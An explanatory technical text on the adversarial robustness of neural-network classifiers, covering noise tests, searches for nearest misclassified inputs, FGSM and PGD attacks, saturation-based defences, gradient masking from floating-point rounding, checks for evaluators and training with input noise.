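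Some sigmoid networks passed the test easily. On a problem with five well-separated classes, a network with five hidden units and α = 1 remained predictable even with 100% noise.

The satellite-image test used 3,397 training samples and 3% noise, and three of its five inputs were stable. Even when all 100 noisy copies of an input stayed in the right cluster, the true failure rate at that noise level could be as high as about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no failures in 100 copies about once in 20 tests.

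Duch's 2003 evidence is visual and covers only a few small networks. He did not count how many noisy copies changed class or measure how confident the networks were in their wrong answers. Anyone who repeats the test should report, for each input and noise level, the share of copies that change class, the share that do so at more than 90% confidence and, with separate sigmoid outputs, the share for which every output is low.

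### Searching for the nearest misclassified input

A search replaces random changes with a deliberate attempt to find the shortest one that works. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, stated this as a minimisation problem. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong class l, find the change r that

- minimises the Euclidean length ‖r‖
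- gives the changed image x + r the class l
- keeps every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The smallest result over all wrong classes is the distance to the border, apart from the restriction on pixel values. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum instead:

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change short, and the second makes class l more likely. The method varies the constant c to find a short change that still produces class l. It would find the shortest such change if the loss were a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the input. For a neural network the loss generally isn't convex, so the search may find a longer change than necessary.

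They applied the search to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. Their measure of distortion is the square root of the average squared change per pixel, which is the Euclidean length divided by √784 = 28. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3 to each pixel:

| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Average distortion found | Error with noise 0.1 | Error with noise 0.3 |
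|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Sigmoid, two layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Sigmoid, two layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |

The distortions are averages over the training images and are large enough to reduce accuracy on those images to zero. The changed digits are still easy to read. Random noise of 0.1 is stronger than the distortion found for either sigmoid network, yet it caused no errors in either. Noise of 0.3, about five times that distortion, caused errors on only about 5% of the images. With noise of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but 51% were still classified correctly.

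The 0% result comes from images that Szegedy and colleagues had used to train the networks. They also trained three sigmoid networks, each on half the training images. Adding noise of 0.1 to new images raised these networks' error rates from 2.0–2.1% to 2.6–2.8%. Random noise causes some errors on new data, but far fewer than a search does.

The linear classifiers have no hidden layer, yet changing the answer of the one with the least weight decay took about the same average distortion as for the sigmoid networks. So a decision border can lie close to the data without saturated hidden units.

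Among the linear classifiers, the average distortion more than doubled as weight decay increased, but the test error rose from 7.4% to 20%. The direction of the weights also contributed to the increase in distortion. A longer distance to the border is not an improvement by itself. A classifier that assigns every input to the same class is useless, yet its distance is infinite because it has no border. Comparisons of distance should therefore include accuracy.

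### Why random noise misses nearby errors

For the sigmoid network with two layers of 100 units, the search changed the answer with an average distortion of 0.058, or a Euclidean length of 1.62. Noise of 0.1 per pixel has a typical length of 2.8, so it moves an image further than the search does, but most of that movement is parallel to the decision border.

If the border is flat, only the part of the noise perpendicular to it matters. With independent Gaussian noise, this part has the same standard deviation as the noise on a single pixel, 0.1, however many pixels there are. To cross a border 1.62 away, it would have to be about 16 standard deviations from its mean. A search, by contrast, makes its entire change in that direction.

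In general, a random change in d dimensions has to be about √d times as long as the distance to the border to have a reasonable chance of crossing it. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proved this relation for borders with little curvature. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended it to several kinds of noise. The factor depends on the number of features:

| Data | Features | √d |
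|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 3.6 |
| Satellite images | 36 | 6 |
| MNIST | 784 | 28 |

This may partly explain why Duch's noise tests revealed so much. With 13 features, a random change can reach the border without being very long. On larger inputs, a network can pass the same kind of test even though a much shorter change in the right direction would alter its answer.

A search restricted to some directions falls between random noise and a full search. *Robustness of classifiers* shows that in a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, the nearest error is about √(d/m) times as far away as the nearest error overall. For MNIST, where d = 784, the factor is 2.8 with 100 random dimensions, compared with 28 for a single random direction. An attacker who controls only a modest number of independent directions can therefore find errors much closer to the input than random noise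 would.

The calculation for a flat border shows that half of the entire space can lie on the wrong side while noise added to a given image hardly ever reaches it. Szegedy and colleagues described the misclassified inputs as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, but noise can miss these inputs even without such pockets.

A flat border at the average distance doesn't explain all the results, however. With noise of 0.3, such a border would produce about three errors in 100 million copies, but the network made errors on 5% of the images. Some images must have been much closer to the border than average, or the border must have curved around them so that many directions led to an error. A layer of saturated units can produce a border that bends this way, because its cells have edges where hyperplanes meet.

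An experiment by Szegedy and colleagues shows that the direction of a change matters more than its length. They took changes found for a network trained on half of the data, scaled them to a distortion of 0.1 and applied them to the network trained on the other half. The second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The two networks had the same architecture but no training images in common. The directions were therefore not peculiar to the first network.

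A noise test measures how often random changes to an input cause a wrong answer, while a search for the nearest misclassified input measures how small a change can cause one. If random sensor error is the only threat, a test with realistic noise estimates the failure rate directly, and the nearest misclassified input may be so unlikely to occur that it hardly matters. If someone can choose the change, or if real sensor errors follow a systematic pattern, a good result under random noise is weak evidence that the network will be reliable.

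### Upper and lower limits on the distance

A search gives only an upper limit on the distance to the border. Running several different searches and keeping the shortest change found for each input tightens this limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* studies such combined searches, but their result is still an estimate. In 2026, as in 2013, the accuracy of that estimate depends on the quality of the searches used.

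Finding a lower limit, a size below which no change to the input can cause an error, requires a different calculation. Szegedy and colleagues proposed one that uses only the weights. A weight matrix can stretch a change in its input by at most its largest singular value. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 0.25, so a sigmoid layer can stretch a change by at most a quarter of that value. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a limit on how much the whole network can stretch a change.

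For the input 0 in the three-class example, the nearest border is 0.5 away. In the gentle network, the hidden layer multiplies a change in the input by at most 7.07, and the difference between the output weights of A and B multiplies the result by at most 10. A's score is 5 higher than B's, so B's score cannot exceed it within a distance of 5/70.7, or 0.07. The limit for C is 0.10. In the steep network, the hidden weights are 50 times as large, so the guaranteed distance shrinks to 0.0014, although the border is still 0.5 away.

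The guarantee is weak because it assumes every unit is at the steepest point of its sigmoid. At the input 0, the units of both networks are on almost flat parts of their sigmoids, so large weights make this lower limit much too low.

The same problem occurs in large networks. For the eight main layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. These ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, even before accounting for the normalisation between layers. They stressed that large limits don't prove there are errors nearby, though sufficiently small ones would rule them out. A search did find such errors in AlexNet, with an average distortion of only 0.0065 over 64 images.

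### What to record

The most important figure for each correctly classified input is the length of the shortest change found that causes an error. This length is meaningful only alongside the norm, the allowed range of each feature and the searches used. The results should also include the number of inputs for which the searches found no such change. Leaving these inputs out would make the average distance look shorter, and counting them as safe would make it look longer than the evidence supports.

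An average can also hide the inputs most at risk. If 90 inputs are 1 unit from the border and 10 are 0.01 away, the average is 0.9. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) measures robustness by the average distance and contrasts it with the margin of a support vector machine, which is the smallest distance from any training input to the border. A support vector machine is trained to make this margin as large as possible. A low percentile, such as the distance that 5% of inputs fall below, is a useful figure between the average and the minimum because a single unusual input has little effect on it.

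The network's confidence after its answer changes needs to be recorded separately from the distance to the nearest misclassified input. That input lies almost exactly on the border, where the two leading classes tie, so measuring confidence there is not enough. With two classes, it is close to 50% however large the weights are. One solution is to move twice as far from the original input in the same direction and measure the confidence there. Another is to search for the nearest input that the network misclassifies with at least 90% confidence.

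The following table applies these measures to the three-class example, starting from the input 0.49 with true class A. The middle column is the gentle network after multiplying its output weights and biases by ten:

| | Gentle | Gentle, larger output weights | Steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation ρ for the inputs 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.9999 |
| Distance to the border | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
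| Confidence in the wrong class at twice that distance | 45% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Distance to an error with 90% confidence | 0.08 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

All three networks are equally easy to push into an error from this input. Making the error confident requires a change about eight times as long in the gentle network, but only slightly longer in the other two.

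## Saturation as a defence, and tests that it misleads

Large weights and saturated units can also appear to protect a network. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained sigmoid networks to saturate and reported 94% accuracy under an attack that reduced ordinary networks to 0%. They were responding to an earlier explanation that attributes adversarial perturbations to networks being too linear.

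### Small changes that add up

The explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and starts with a single weighted sum. If an attacker adds a change η to the input x, the sum goes from w·x to w·x + w·η. Suppose no feature may change by more than ε. The attacker gains most by moving every feature by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative:

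η = ε sign(w)

The sum then rises by εmn, where n is the number of features and m is the average size of a weight. Each feature changes by only ε, but the combined effect on the sum grows with n. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the sum rises by 19.6. If the signs of the changes are random instead, and all the weights have the same size, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by only 0.7.

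This argument does not involve saturation. It explains why Szegedy and colleagues could fool linear classifiers about as easily as sigmoid networks. It also shows that, under the maximum norm, the distance from an input to the border of a single sigmoid unit is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input (1, 1), this distance is 2/7, or about 0.29. Like the Euclidean distance, it does not depend on the gain.

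For a network with hidden layers, Goodfellow and his co-authors treated the loss J as approximately linear around the input and put the input gradient in the place of w:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient per input, whereas a search for the shortest change needs many. It uses only the signs of the gradient, so a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ works as well as a gradient of 1. If the gradient is exactly zero, however, its sign is also zero and the method changes nothing.

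For a single sigmoid unit FGSM is exact. A unit that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors made 99% errors after FGSM with ε = 0.25. On larger problems, Goodfellow and colleagues also recorded the confidence of the wrong answers:

| Classifier | Data and ε | Errors under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax without hidden layer | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
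| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

(A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so it is linear in pieces.)

The radial basis function network was still wrong on more than half of the images, but it was hardly ever confident about them. Its average confidence on unchanged images was 60.6%. Its outputs are high only near a learned centre and need not add up to 1, so an image that moves away from every centre gets a low output for every class. On images of pure random noise, the maxout network had more than 50% confidence in some class 98% of the time, with an average confidence of 93%, while the radial basis function network never did. However, the radial basis function network had no hidden layer and was much less accurate than the others, and deeper versions still made many errors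 on the training data after training.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are easy to fool because designers keep them nearly linear to make them easy to train. They applied this explanation to sigmoid networks too, since developers tune these so that most units stay out of saturation. If they are right, strongly saturated units might make a network harder to fool, though also harder to train.

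### Training a network to saturate

Nayebi and Ganguli drew this conclusion, with a further argument from biology. The branches of a nerve cell contain switch-like elements that are mostly far below or far above their thresholds, which limits how many small inputs can simply add up. To get a similar state in a network, they added a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ s(a)(1 − s(a))

The sum runs over the total input a of every unit, including those in the output layer. Each term is the slope of a sigmoid, so saturated units add almost nothing to the penalty. For ReLU units the penalty was max(0, a), which pushes units toward an output of 0. Enlarging the weights reduces the sigmoid penalty, so the penalty works against weight decay. λ was raised slowly from 0 during training, up to 1.74 for the sigmoid network, because training did not work well otherwise.

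They tested the networks on MNIST, using FGSM for the attack. For comparison they also used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images as well as the original ones. Each cell gives the accuracy on unchanged images, then under attack:

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6%, 0% | 98.1%, 0.4% | 99.4%, 5.6% |
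| Adversarial | 92.3%, 81.7% | 92.3%, 91.0% | 99.3%, 83.8% |
| Saturating | 97.0%, 94.4% | 95.2%, 94.6% | 99.3%, 98.5% |

The saturated networks, though trained without any attacked images, did better under attack than the adversarially trained ones. The sigmoid network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

To explain this, Nayebi and Ganguli moved in a straight line between confidently classified images of two different digits and measured how fast the class probabilities changed. The probabilities changed fairly smoothly in the ordinary network, but in the saturated network they stayed almost constant over long stretches and then changed sharply. At that point, the saturated network was sensitive to only one direction in the input, while the ordinary network was sensitive to several. An attacker who follows gradients would therefore have almost no slope to use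 on the flat stretches and few useful directions elsewhere.

A stronger attack that uses estimated second derivatives usually fooled the ordinary network within one or two iterations, but failed against the saturated one in most cases even after 1,000. Another, using Adam, failed to turn some digits into others, such as a 3 into a 7, even after 30 million steps.

One would expect narrow transition bands to produce a flat map with sharp peaks. The width of the flat stretch does not measure the distance to the border, because the line between two digits may not follow the shortest route to it. The evidence that no short route existed came from the attacks, which all relied on gradients.

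### Why the attack found nothing

In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge trained three-layer networks with the same penalty and got nearly the same result. Their saturated sigmoid network had 97.2% accuracy on unchanged images and 96.6% under FGSM. More than 98% of its gradient elements were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary network's. For 97.9% of the images every element was zero, so FGSM returned the original image.

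In exact arithmetic the slope of a sigmoid is never zero, but rounding on a computer can make it zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 0.00000006. For a total input of 20, the sigmoid's true output is 1 − 0.000000002, which the computer rounds to 1. Standard code then computes the slope as h(1 − h) = 1 × 0 = 0, where h is the stored output. Numbers near 0 can be stored much more finely, so for negative total inputs the computed slope becomes zero only below about −104.

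Several layers make this worse, because the gradient with respect to the input contains the product of their slopes. Three slopes of 10⁻¹⁶ multiply to 10⁻⁴⁸, which is below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the product as zero, although each slope is nonzero.

For example, the steep three-class network with g = 1000 predicts C at x = 0.54, only 0.02 from the border with B. The total inputs of its hidden units are 40 and 20, so both outputs round to 1 and both slopes to 0. FGSM with ε = 0.03 therefore leaves x at 0.54, and an evaluator would count the input as safe. Computing the gradient with g = 20 instead gives slopes of 0.21 and 0.24 and a loss gradient of about −16. FGSM then moves x to 0.51, where the original network predicts B with 98.7% confidence.

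Brendel and Bethge applied this remedy by reducing the gain of the sigmoids, computing the gradient in the modified network, and testing the changed image on the original network. After a moderate reduction, strongly saturated units still have outputs near 0 or 1, but their slopes become large enough for the computer to represent. In the saturated network, FGSM succeeded on most images once the gain was below a thousandth of its original value. The network's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%, slightly below the ordinary network's 2.5% under plain FGSM.

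This state is called gradient masking. Misclassified inputs exist nearby, but an attack cannot use the gradients to find them. The images that Brendel and Bethge found had existed all along, and the saturation penalty had only kept FGSM from finding them.

They could not test the original networks because they did not have the code, and they allowed that details of the implementation might differ. Their result therefore does not prove that Nayebi and Ganguli's networks would fail in the same way, but it does show that the original attacks cannot distinguish real robustness from the effects of rounding. The image kept changing during the 30 million steps of Adam, but that does not settle the matter, because gradients made up largely of rounding errors can also change an image without bringing it closer to the border.

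The penalty had a different effect in the ReLU network, where Brendel and Bethge found that the softmax was saturated. If the predicted probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, they match the label, so the gradient at the output is zero, and so is every gradient computed from it. Scaling down the output layer before computing the gradient reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. A network without sigmoid units can therefore mislead a test in the same way if its logits are large enough.

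### Rounding errors in ordinary networks

Ordinary training with cross-entropy also makes logits grow, so they can become large without a deliberate defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), by Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, gives a clear example in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, and the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy with ordinary training.

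They attacked two of these networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small gradient steps and, after each step, brings it back to within ε of the original. For both a small convolutional network and the larger ResNet-20, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles tested. ResNet-20 also had zero gradients for all 500 empty bubbles. In these groups, the average confidence was 1.0 for the correct class and 0.0 for the other. A linear support vector machine trained on the same images had no zero gradients.

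Mahmood and colleagues traced the zero gradients to the softmax layer and 32-bit arithmetic. A faster, lower-precision number format on Nvidia chips made the problem worse. As far as they knew, all earlier examples of gradient masking had come from attempts at defence.

For empty bubbles, the small network's average confidence also printed as 1.0, but the first gradient was never zero, because the probability of the wrong class averaged about 10⁻²¹, which is still representable. Such a nonzero gradient can still be wrong. Barron and colleagues found that when the target logit's lead is large, standard code rounds its derivative to zero while the derivatives for the other logits remain nonzero.

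Multiplying the gentle three-class network's output weights and biases by ten makes FGSM step the wrong way at x = 0.60. The network predicts C there, with a logit 33 above B's, and moving x down toward the border at 0.52 would raise the loss. But the code rounds the loss's derivative with respect to C's logit to zero and keeps the one for B's, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Because B's logit rises with x, the computed gradient points up. FGSM with ε = 0.09 therefore moves x to 0.69, where the prediction is still C. A step down to 0.51 would have changed it to B.

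Rounding distorts published results more for some networks than for others. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, divided all logits by the gap Δ between the two largest before computing the cross-entropy, and treated Δ as a constant when taking the gradient. With two classes and Δ = 20, the derivative of the ordinary loss with respect to the gap is 0.000000002 in size, which the computer may round to zero. Dividing by Δ raises this to 0.013. Their refined version also multiplies the rescaled logits by a factor recomputed at every step to keep the relative rounding error as small as possible.

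They attacked published defences for 100 steps and compared the remaining accuracy with that under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks that used at least 4,900. These are four of the networks for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255:

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Refined scaled loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.2% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
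| TRADES | 55.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| MMA training | 47.7% | 47.1% | 39.8% |

Rescaling the logits removed 39 percentage points of apparent robustness for the first network, but between 0.6 and 3.2 points for the other 14 networks tested on CIFAR-10 with this ε. So rounding and badly scaled logits can account for almost all of the error in one evaluation and very little in most. A better-scaled loss is also not enough by itself, since AutoAttack found errors on a further 7% of the images for MMA training.

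### Gradients that mislead without vanishing

A network can mask its gradients even if none of them is close to zero. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM. One network, trained with ε = 16/255, had an accuracy of 71% on unchanged images, 77% under FGSM with ε = 8/255, and 0% under PGD with the same ε.

Gomes followed the loss along the gradient and found that in such networks it rose sharply near the image, then quickly fell. A single large step jumps over this peak to where the loss is low, while PGD takes smaller steps and can change direction. The gradients here were large, so counting zero gradients would not have detected the problem.

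The choice of loss can matter as much as the number of steps. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a training method that held up well against standard gradient attacks with cross-entropy. Under an attack with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides one gap between logits by another, an EfficientNet-B0 trained this way kept only 0.2% accuracy. Adding a penalty on the logits raised this to 28.4% but lowered accuracy somewhat under the cross-entropy attacks. The same penalty raised a small vision transformer's accuracy under the DLR attack only from 14.0% to 15.9%.

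### What survives of each view

The linearity argument still holds, including for saturated networks. A sigmoid unit saturates only after it has added up its inputs, so many small changes can still combine to switch it, and a higher gain does not make this harder. But the argument does not establish that linearity is the only cause of nearby errors. Brendel and Bethge's saturated network also had them, even though its units were near-perfect switches.

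The claim about radial basis function networks also holds, as a claim about confidence. Those networks still misclassified 55% of the images under FGSM, though this was fewer than the others did. Their advantage was their low confidence in the wrong answers, by which a user could have recognised the errors.

Nayebi and Ganguli were right that saturation makes the map from inputs to probabilities flat in most places, but this flatness doesn't imply robustness. For the predicted class to change, its probability has to fall somewhere along the way, and the whole fall can happen in a narrow band next to the input.

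A larger comparison is also evidence against the idea that saturating units make a network less sensitive. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether their hidden units were ReLUs or hard sigmoids. A hard sigmoid rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on both sides. All the networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. For each network, the researchers computed the Jacobian of the class probabilities at the test images and averaged its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ReLU networks tended to have the lower average, although their units have no upper limit, and they tended to lose less accuracy between training and test images.

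The higher average slope of the hard-sigmoid networks may mean that they have more borders near the data, not just steeper ones. In one dimension, crossing a border raises a probability from 0 to 1, so over an interval of length L each border adds 1/L to the average slope, however steep it is. A higher average would then require more borders. Real test images are not spread evenly over an interval, so this is only a plausible reading of the result.

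The comparison measures average sensitivity to tiny random changes, so it does not show that ReLU networks resist a search better. The norm is also unreliable for single inputs. Novak and colleagues found misclassified images with norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. When a network gives a wrong class a probability near 1, small changes to the input barely change its probabilities, just as when it is right.

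A second argument by Nayebi and Ganguli concerns the distance to the border. Their saturated networks had many weights near zero and a few very large ones. They calculated that, in a linear classifier, such a distribution can increase the change per feature needed to cause an error, relative to the average feature size. Replacing the ordinary network's weights with the saturated network's increased this ratio by up to 300%. The calculation involves no gradients, so Brendel and Bethge's reply does not refute it. But it assumes random, nearly perpendicular weight vectors and an input identical to one of them. It is unclear whether the result carries over to images of digits, and the 1.7% accuracy in the reproduction suggests that any such effect was too small to help against changes of the size tested there.

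Fontana tried to keep the benefit of saturation without the vanishing gradients. In his networks, the positive weights of each unit add up to 1 and the negative ones to at most 1 in size, and the sigmoid has a fixed gain of 8. The sigmoid's input therefore stays between −8 and 8, and its slope cannot fall below 0.0003, which a computer represents easily. A training term still pushes outputs towards 0 or 1, and two other measures favour units that respond only when many of their inputs are active at once. The limit on the weights also restricts an attacker, who with ε = 0.25 can shift the weighted sum of a first-layer unit by at most 0.5.

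On MNIST, the network had 96.4% accuracy on unchanged images, compared with 97.4% for ordinary training. Under attack, the results were:

| ε | Ordinary training, FGSM | Fontana's measures, FGSM | Fontana's measures, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77.4% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| 0.10 | 29.4% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 76.9% | 66.1% |
| 0.30 | 0.0% | 71.4% | 56.9% |

PGD does more damage than FGSM, and larger changes do more damage than smaller ones, as expected if the gradients are informative. Fontana reports no gradient-free attacks and no attacks transferred from other networks, so the figures may still be too high. He also applied all his measures together, so it is impossible to tell whether saturation contributed anything beyond the limit on the weights.

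Later work suggests that adversarial training benefits from informative gradients rather than vanishing ones. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) suspected that the kink in the ReLU, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1, worsens the gradients used for both the attack and the weight updates during training. They replaced the ReLU in a ResNet-50 with a smooth function, a·s(a). Accuracy on ImageNet photographs under PGD with 200 steps rose from 33.0% to 42.3%, and accuracy on unchanged images rose by 0.9 points. Keeping the ReLU and using a smooth slope only to compute gradients gave 36.9% under the same attack. Although a·s(a) contains a sigmoid, it helps because its slope changes gradually.

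### Checks for an evaluator

The two worked examples fail for different reasons, so an evaluator needs more than one check. In the steep network at 0.54, the hidden units are saturated. In the gentle network with larger output weights at 0.60, the softmax is. The table shows which way an attack would move the input, depending on how it computes the direction:

| Source of the direction | Hidden units saturated | Softmax saturated |
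|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient, 32-bit | No movement | Away from the border |
| Cross-entropy gradient, 64-bit | Toward the border | Toward the border |
| Gradient of the gap between the two largest logits, 32-bit | No movement | Toward the border |
| Change in that gap between x − 0.001 and x + 0.001, 32-bit | No movement | Toward the border |
| Cross-entropy gradient of a copy with lower gain, 32-bit | Toward the border | Toward the border |

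The check that takes the least computation is to count, for each input, how many elements of the gradient are exactly zero, and to record the size of the others. This reveals the first failure but not the second. Repeating the calculation with 64-bit numbers reveals both here, but it only postpones the problem. In the steep network, the 64-bit gradient is also zero from about x = 0.56.

An evaluator can handle a saturated softmax by using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, such as the DLR loss or the rescaled cross-entropy of Yu and colleagues. The standard DLR loss does not work with two classes, so Mahmood and colleagues modified it for their ballots. None of these losses helps if the hidden units are saturated, because the logits then have a zero gradient. In that case, the evaluator can lower the gain of the hidden units while computing the gradient, then test the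 resulting adversarial example on the unmodified network.

Gradient-free attacks rely on how the outputs respond to trial changes in the input, so they can also fail where the outputs are flat. In the steep network, trial changes of 0.001 around 0.54 have no effect on the computed logits, whereas a change of −0.03 crosses the border. The trial changes should therefore include some nearly as large as the attack allows. Gomes used a gradient-free attack against the published defence Adversarial Interpolation and measured 73% accuracy, about the same as under PGD, whereas AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39%.

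A transferred attack uses images that fool another network, preferably one with smaller weights, so it does not use the gradients of the network under test. Such attacks often work because different networks tend to make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a maxout network and a softmax classifier without a hidden layer both misclassified an attacked image, the two models chose the same wrong class 85% of the time.

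If a transferred attack causes more errors than a direct one, the direct attack has missed some perturbations that fool the network. There is a hint of this in the same paper, where an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM images computed from its own gradients but 19.6% of those computed from an ordinary network. Goodfellow and colleagues presented these figures as evidence of partial resistance, years before researchers began to treat such a reversal as a warning sign.

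Gomes lists further warning signs from a 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues. Accuracy should keep falling as the permitted change to an image grows. With no limit, it should reach 0%, since an attacker could turn every image into the same plain grey one. Adversarial Interpolation still had 4% accuracy under PGD with no limit. Gomes also considers a large gap between a one-step attack and a stronger one suspicious.

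Evaluators still use such checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests whether attacks on its defence become more successful with more iterations. It also runs AutoAttack, which includes attacks with and without access to the network's gradients. Both *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describe AutoAttack as the standard for such evaluations. An evaluator who runs several attacks should count an input as correctly classified only if it survives all of them, and even then the result is only an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under attack.

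## Training with input noise and penalising gradients

A developer can train the network to counter these faults. One method adds fresh random noise to the inputs at every training step and leaves the labels unchanged. Another adds a term to the loss that penalises large input gradients. The two methods are nearly equivalent when the noise is small, but they can have very different effects on saturated units.

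### How noise flattens a steep unit

Suppose a unit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.50 and the input is 0.49. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the noisy input is above the jump 31% of the time, so the unit's average output is 0.31. At x = 0.50 the average is 0.5, and at 0.40 it is almost 0. The average output rises gradually even though the unit's own output jumps. The shape of the rise depends on the noise distribution. As Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing*, uniform noise turns a step into a straight ramp.

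Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, found an exact formula for units with the output Φ(w·x + b). Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below a, and its curve looks much like the logistic sigmoid. They proved the formula with Fourier transforms, but there is a shorter route:

1. Noise n with standard deviation r in every feature changes the total input by w·n, which is normal with standard deviation r‖w‖.
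2. The average output is the probability that Z is below w·x + b + w·n, which is the same as the probability that Z − w·n is below w·x + b.
3. Z − w·n is normal with variance 1 + r²‖w‖², so

average output = Φ((w·x + b) / √(1 + r²‖w‖²))

Averaging over the noise thus has the same effect as dividing the weights and the bias by √(1 + r²‖w‖²). For r = 0.1:

| Length of the weight vector | Effective length under noise |
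|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 7.07 |
| 50 | 9.81 |
| 1000 | 10.00 |

The effective length of the weight vector stays below 1/r however large the weights are, and small weights hardly change. The bias shrinks by the same factor as the weights, so averaging a trained unit's output over input noise makes it less steep without moving its hyperplane away from the data.

The formula is exact for a network with one hidden layer of such units and a linear output, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For logistic units the formula is approximate, and it limits the effective gain to about 1.7/r. In the steep three-class network from the earlier sections, noise of r = 0.085 lowers the effective gain from 1000 to about 20, which is the gain of the gentle network.

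This applies to the logits, not the probabilities, because softmax is not linear. At x = 0.49 with noise of 0.02, averaging the steep network's logits and then applying softmax gives class A a probability of 87%. Averaging the probabilities gives 69%, which is close to the share of noisy inputs that stay in A's region.

Reed and colleagues checked the formula on a network with two inputs, three hidden units and a linear output. At each point of a 64 × 64 grid, they averaged the output over 2,000 noisy samples with r = 0.1. The root-mean-square difference between these averages and the formula was 0.0145. Even an exact formula would differ somewhat from the averages, because an average over 2,000 samples has a random error of about 2% of the output's standard deviation. The sampling took about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time, and the formula took a few seconds.

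### What training with noise changes

Unlike averaging a finished network over noisy inputs, training with noise changes which weights are best. Consider a training set with one feature and two equally common inputs, one at −m with label 0 and one at m with label 1. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation r, the odds that a noisy input at position u came from the second are exp(2mu/r²) to 1. A logistic unit with a weight of 2m/r² and its border at 0 gives exactly these odds, so it has the lowest possible average cross-entropy. The best border is therefore midway between the two inputs, and there is a single best weight. Without noise, the loss would keep falling as the weight grew, and many positions of the border would do equally well.

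Input noise can also rotate the decision border. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, describe a linear model whose training data vary in only one feature. Gradient descent leaves the weights of all the other features at their random starting values because those weights never affect the training loss, but an attacker can still exploit them. For example, a logistic unit with a weight of 1 on the useful feature and 0.1 on each of 100 unused ones has a weight vector of length 1.41, and its absolute weights add up to 11. With noise on the unused features, their weights raise the training loss, so training shrinks them. If they fall to zero, the distance from the training inputs to the border grows by 41% under the Euclidean norm and elevenfold under the maximum norm.

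Reed and Marks illustrate the effect on a larger network with 671 weights, which they deliberately overtrained on only 31 points. It formed a very convoluted border. When they trained it from the same starting weights for the same time, but with noise of 0.1, the border was much smoother. They show this in a single picture and did not measure distances.

### Small noise as a gradient penalty

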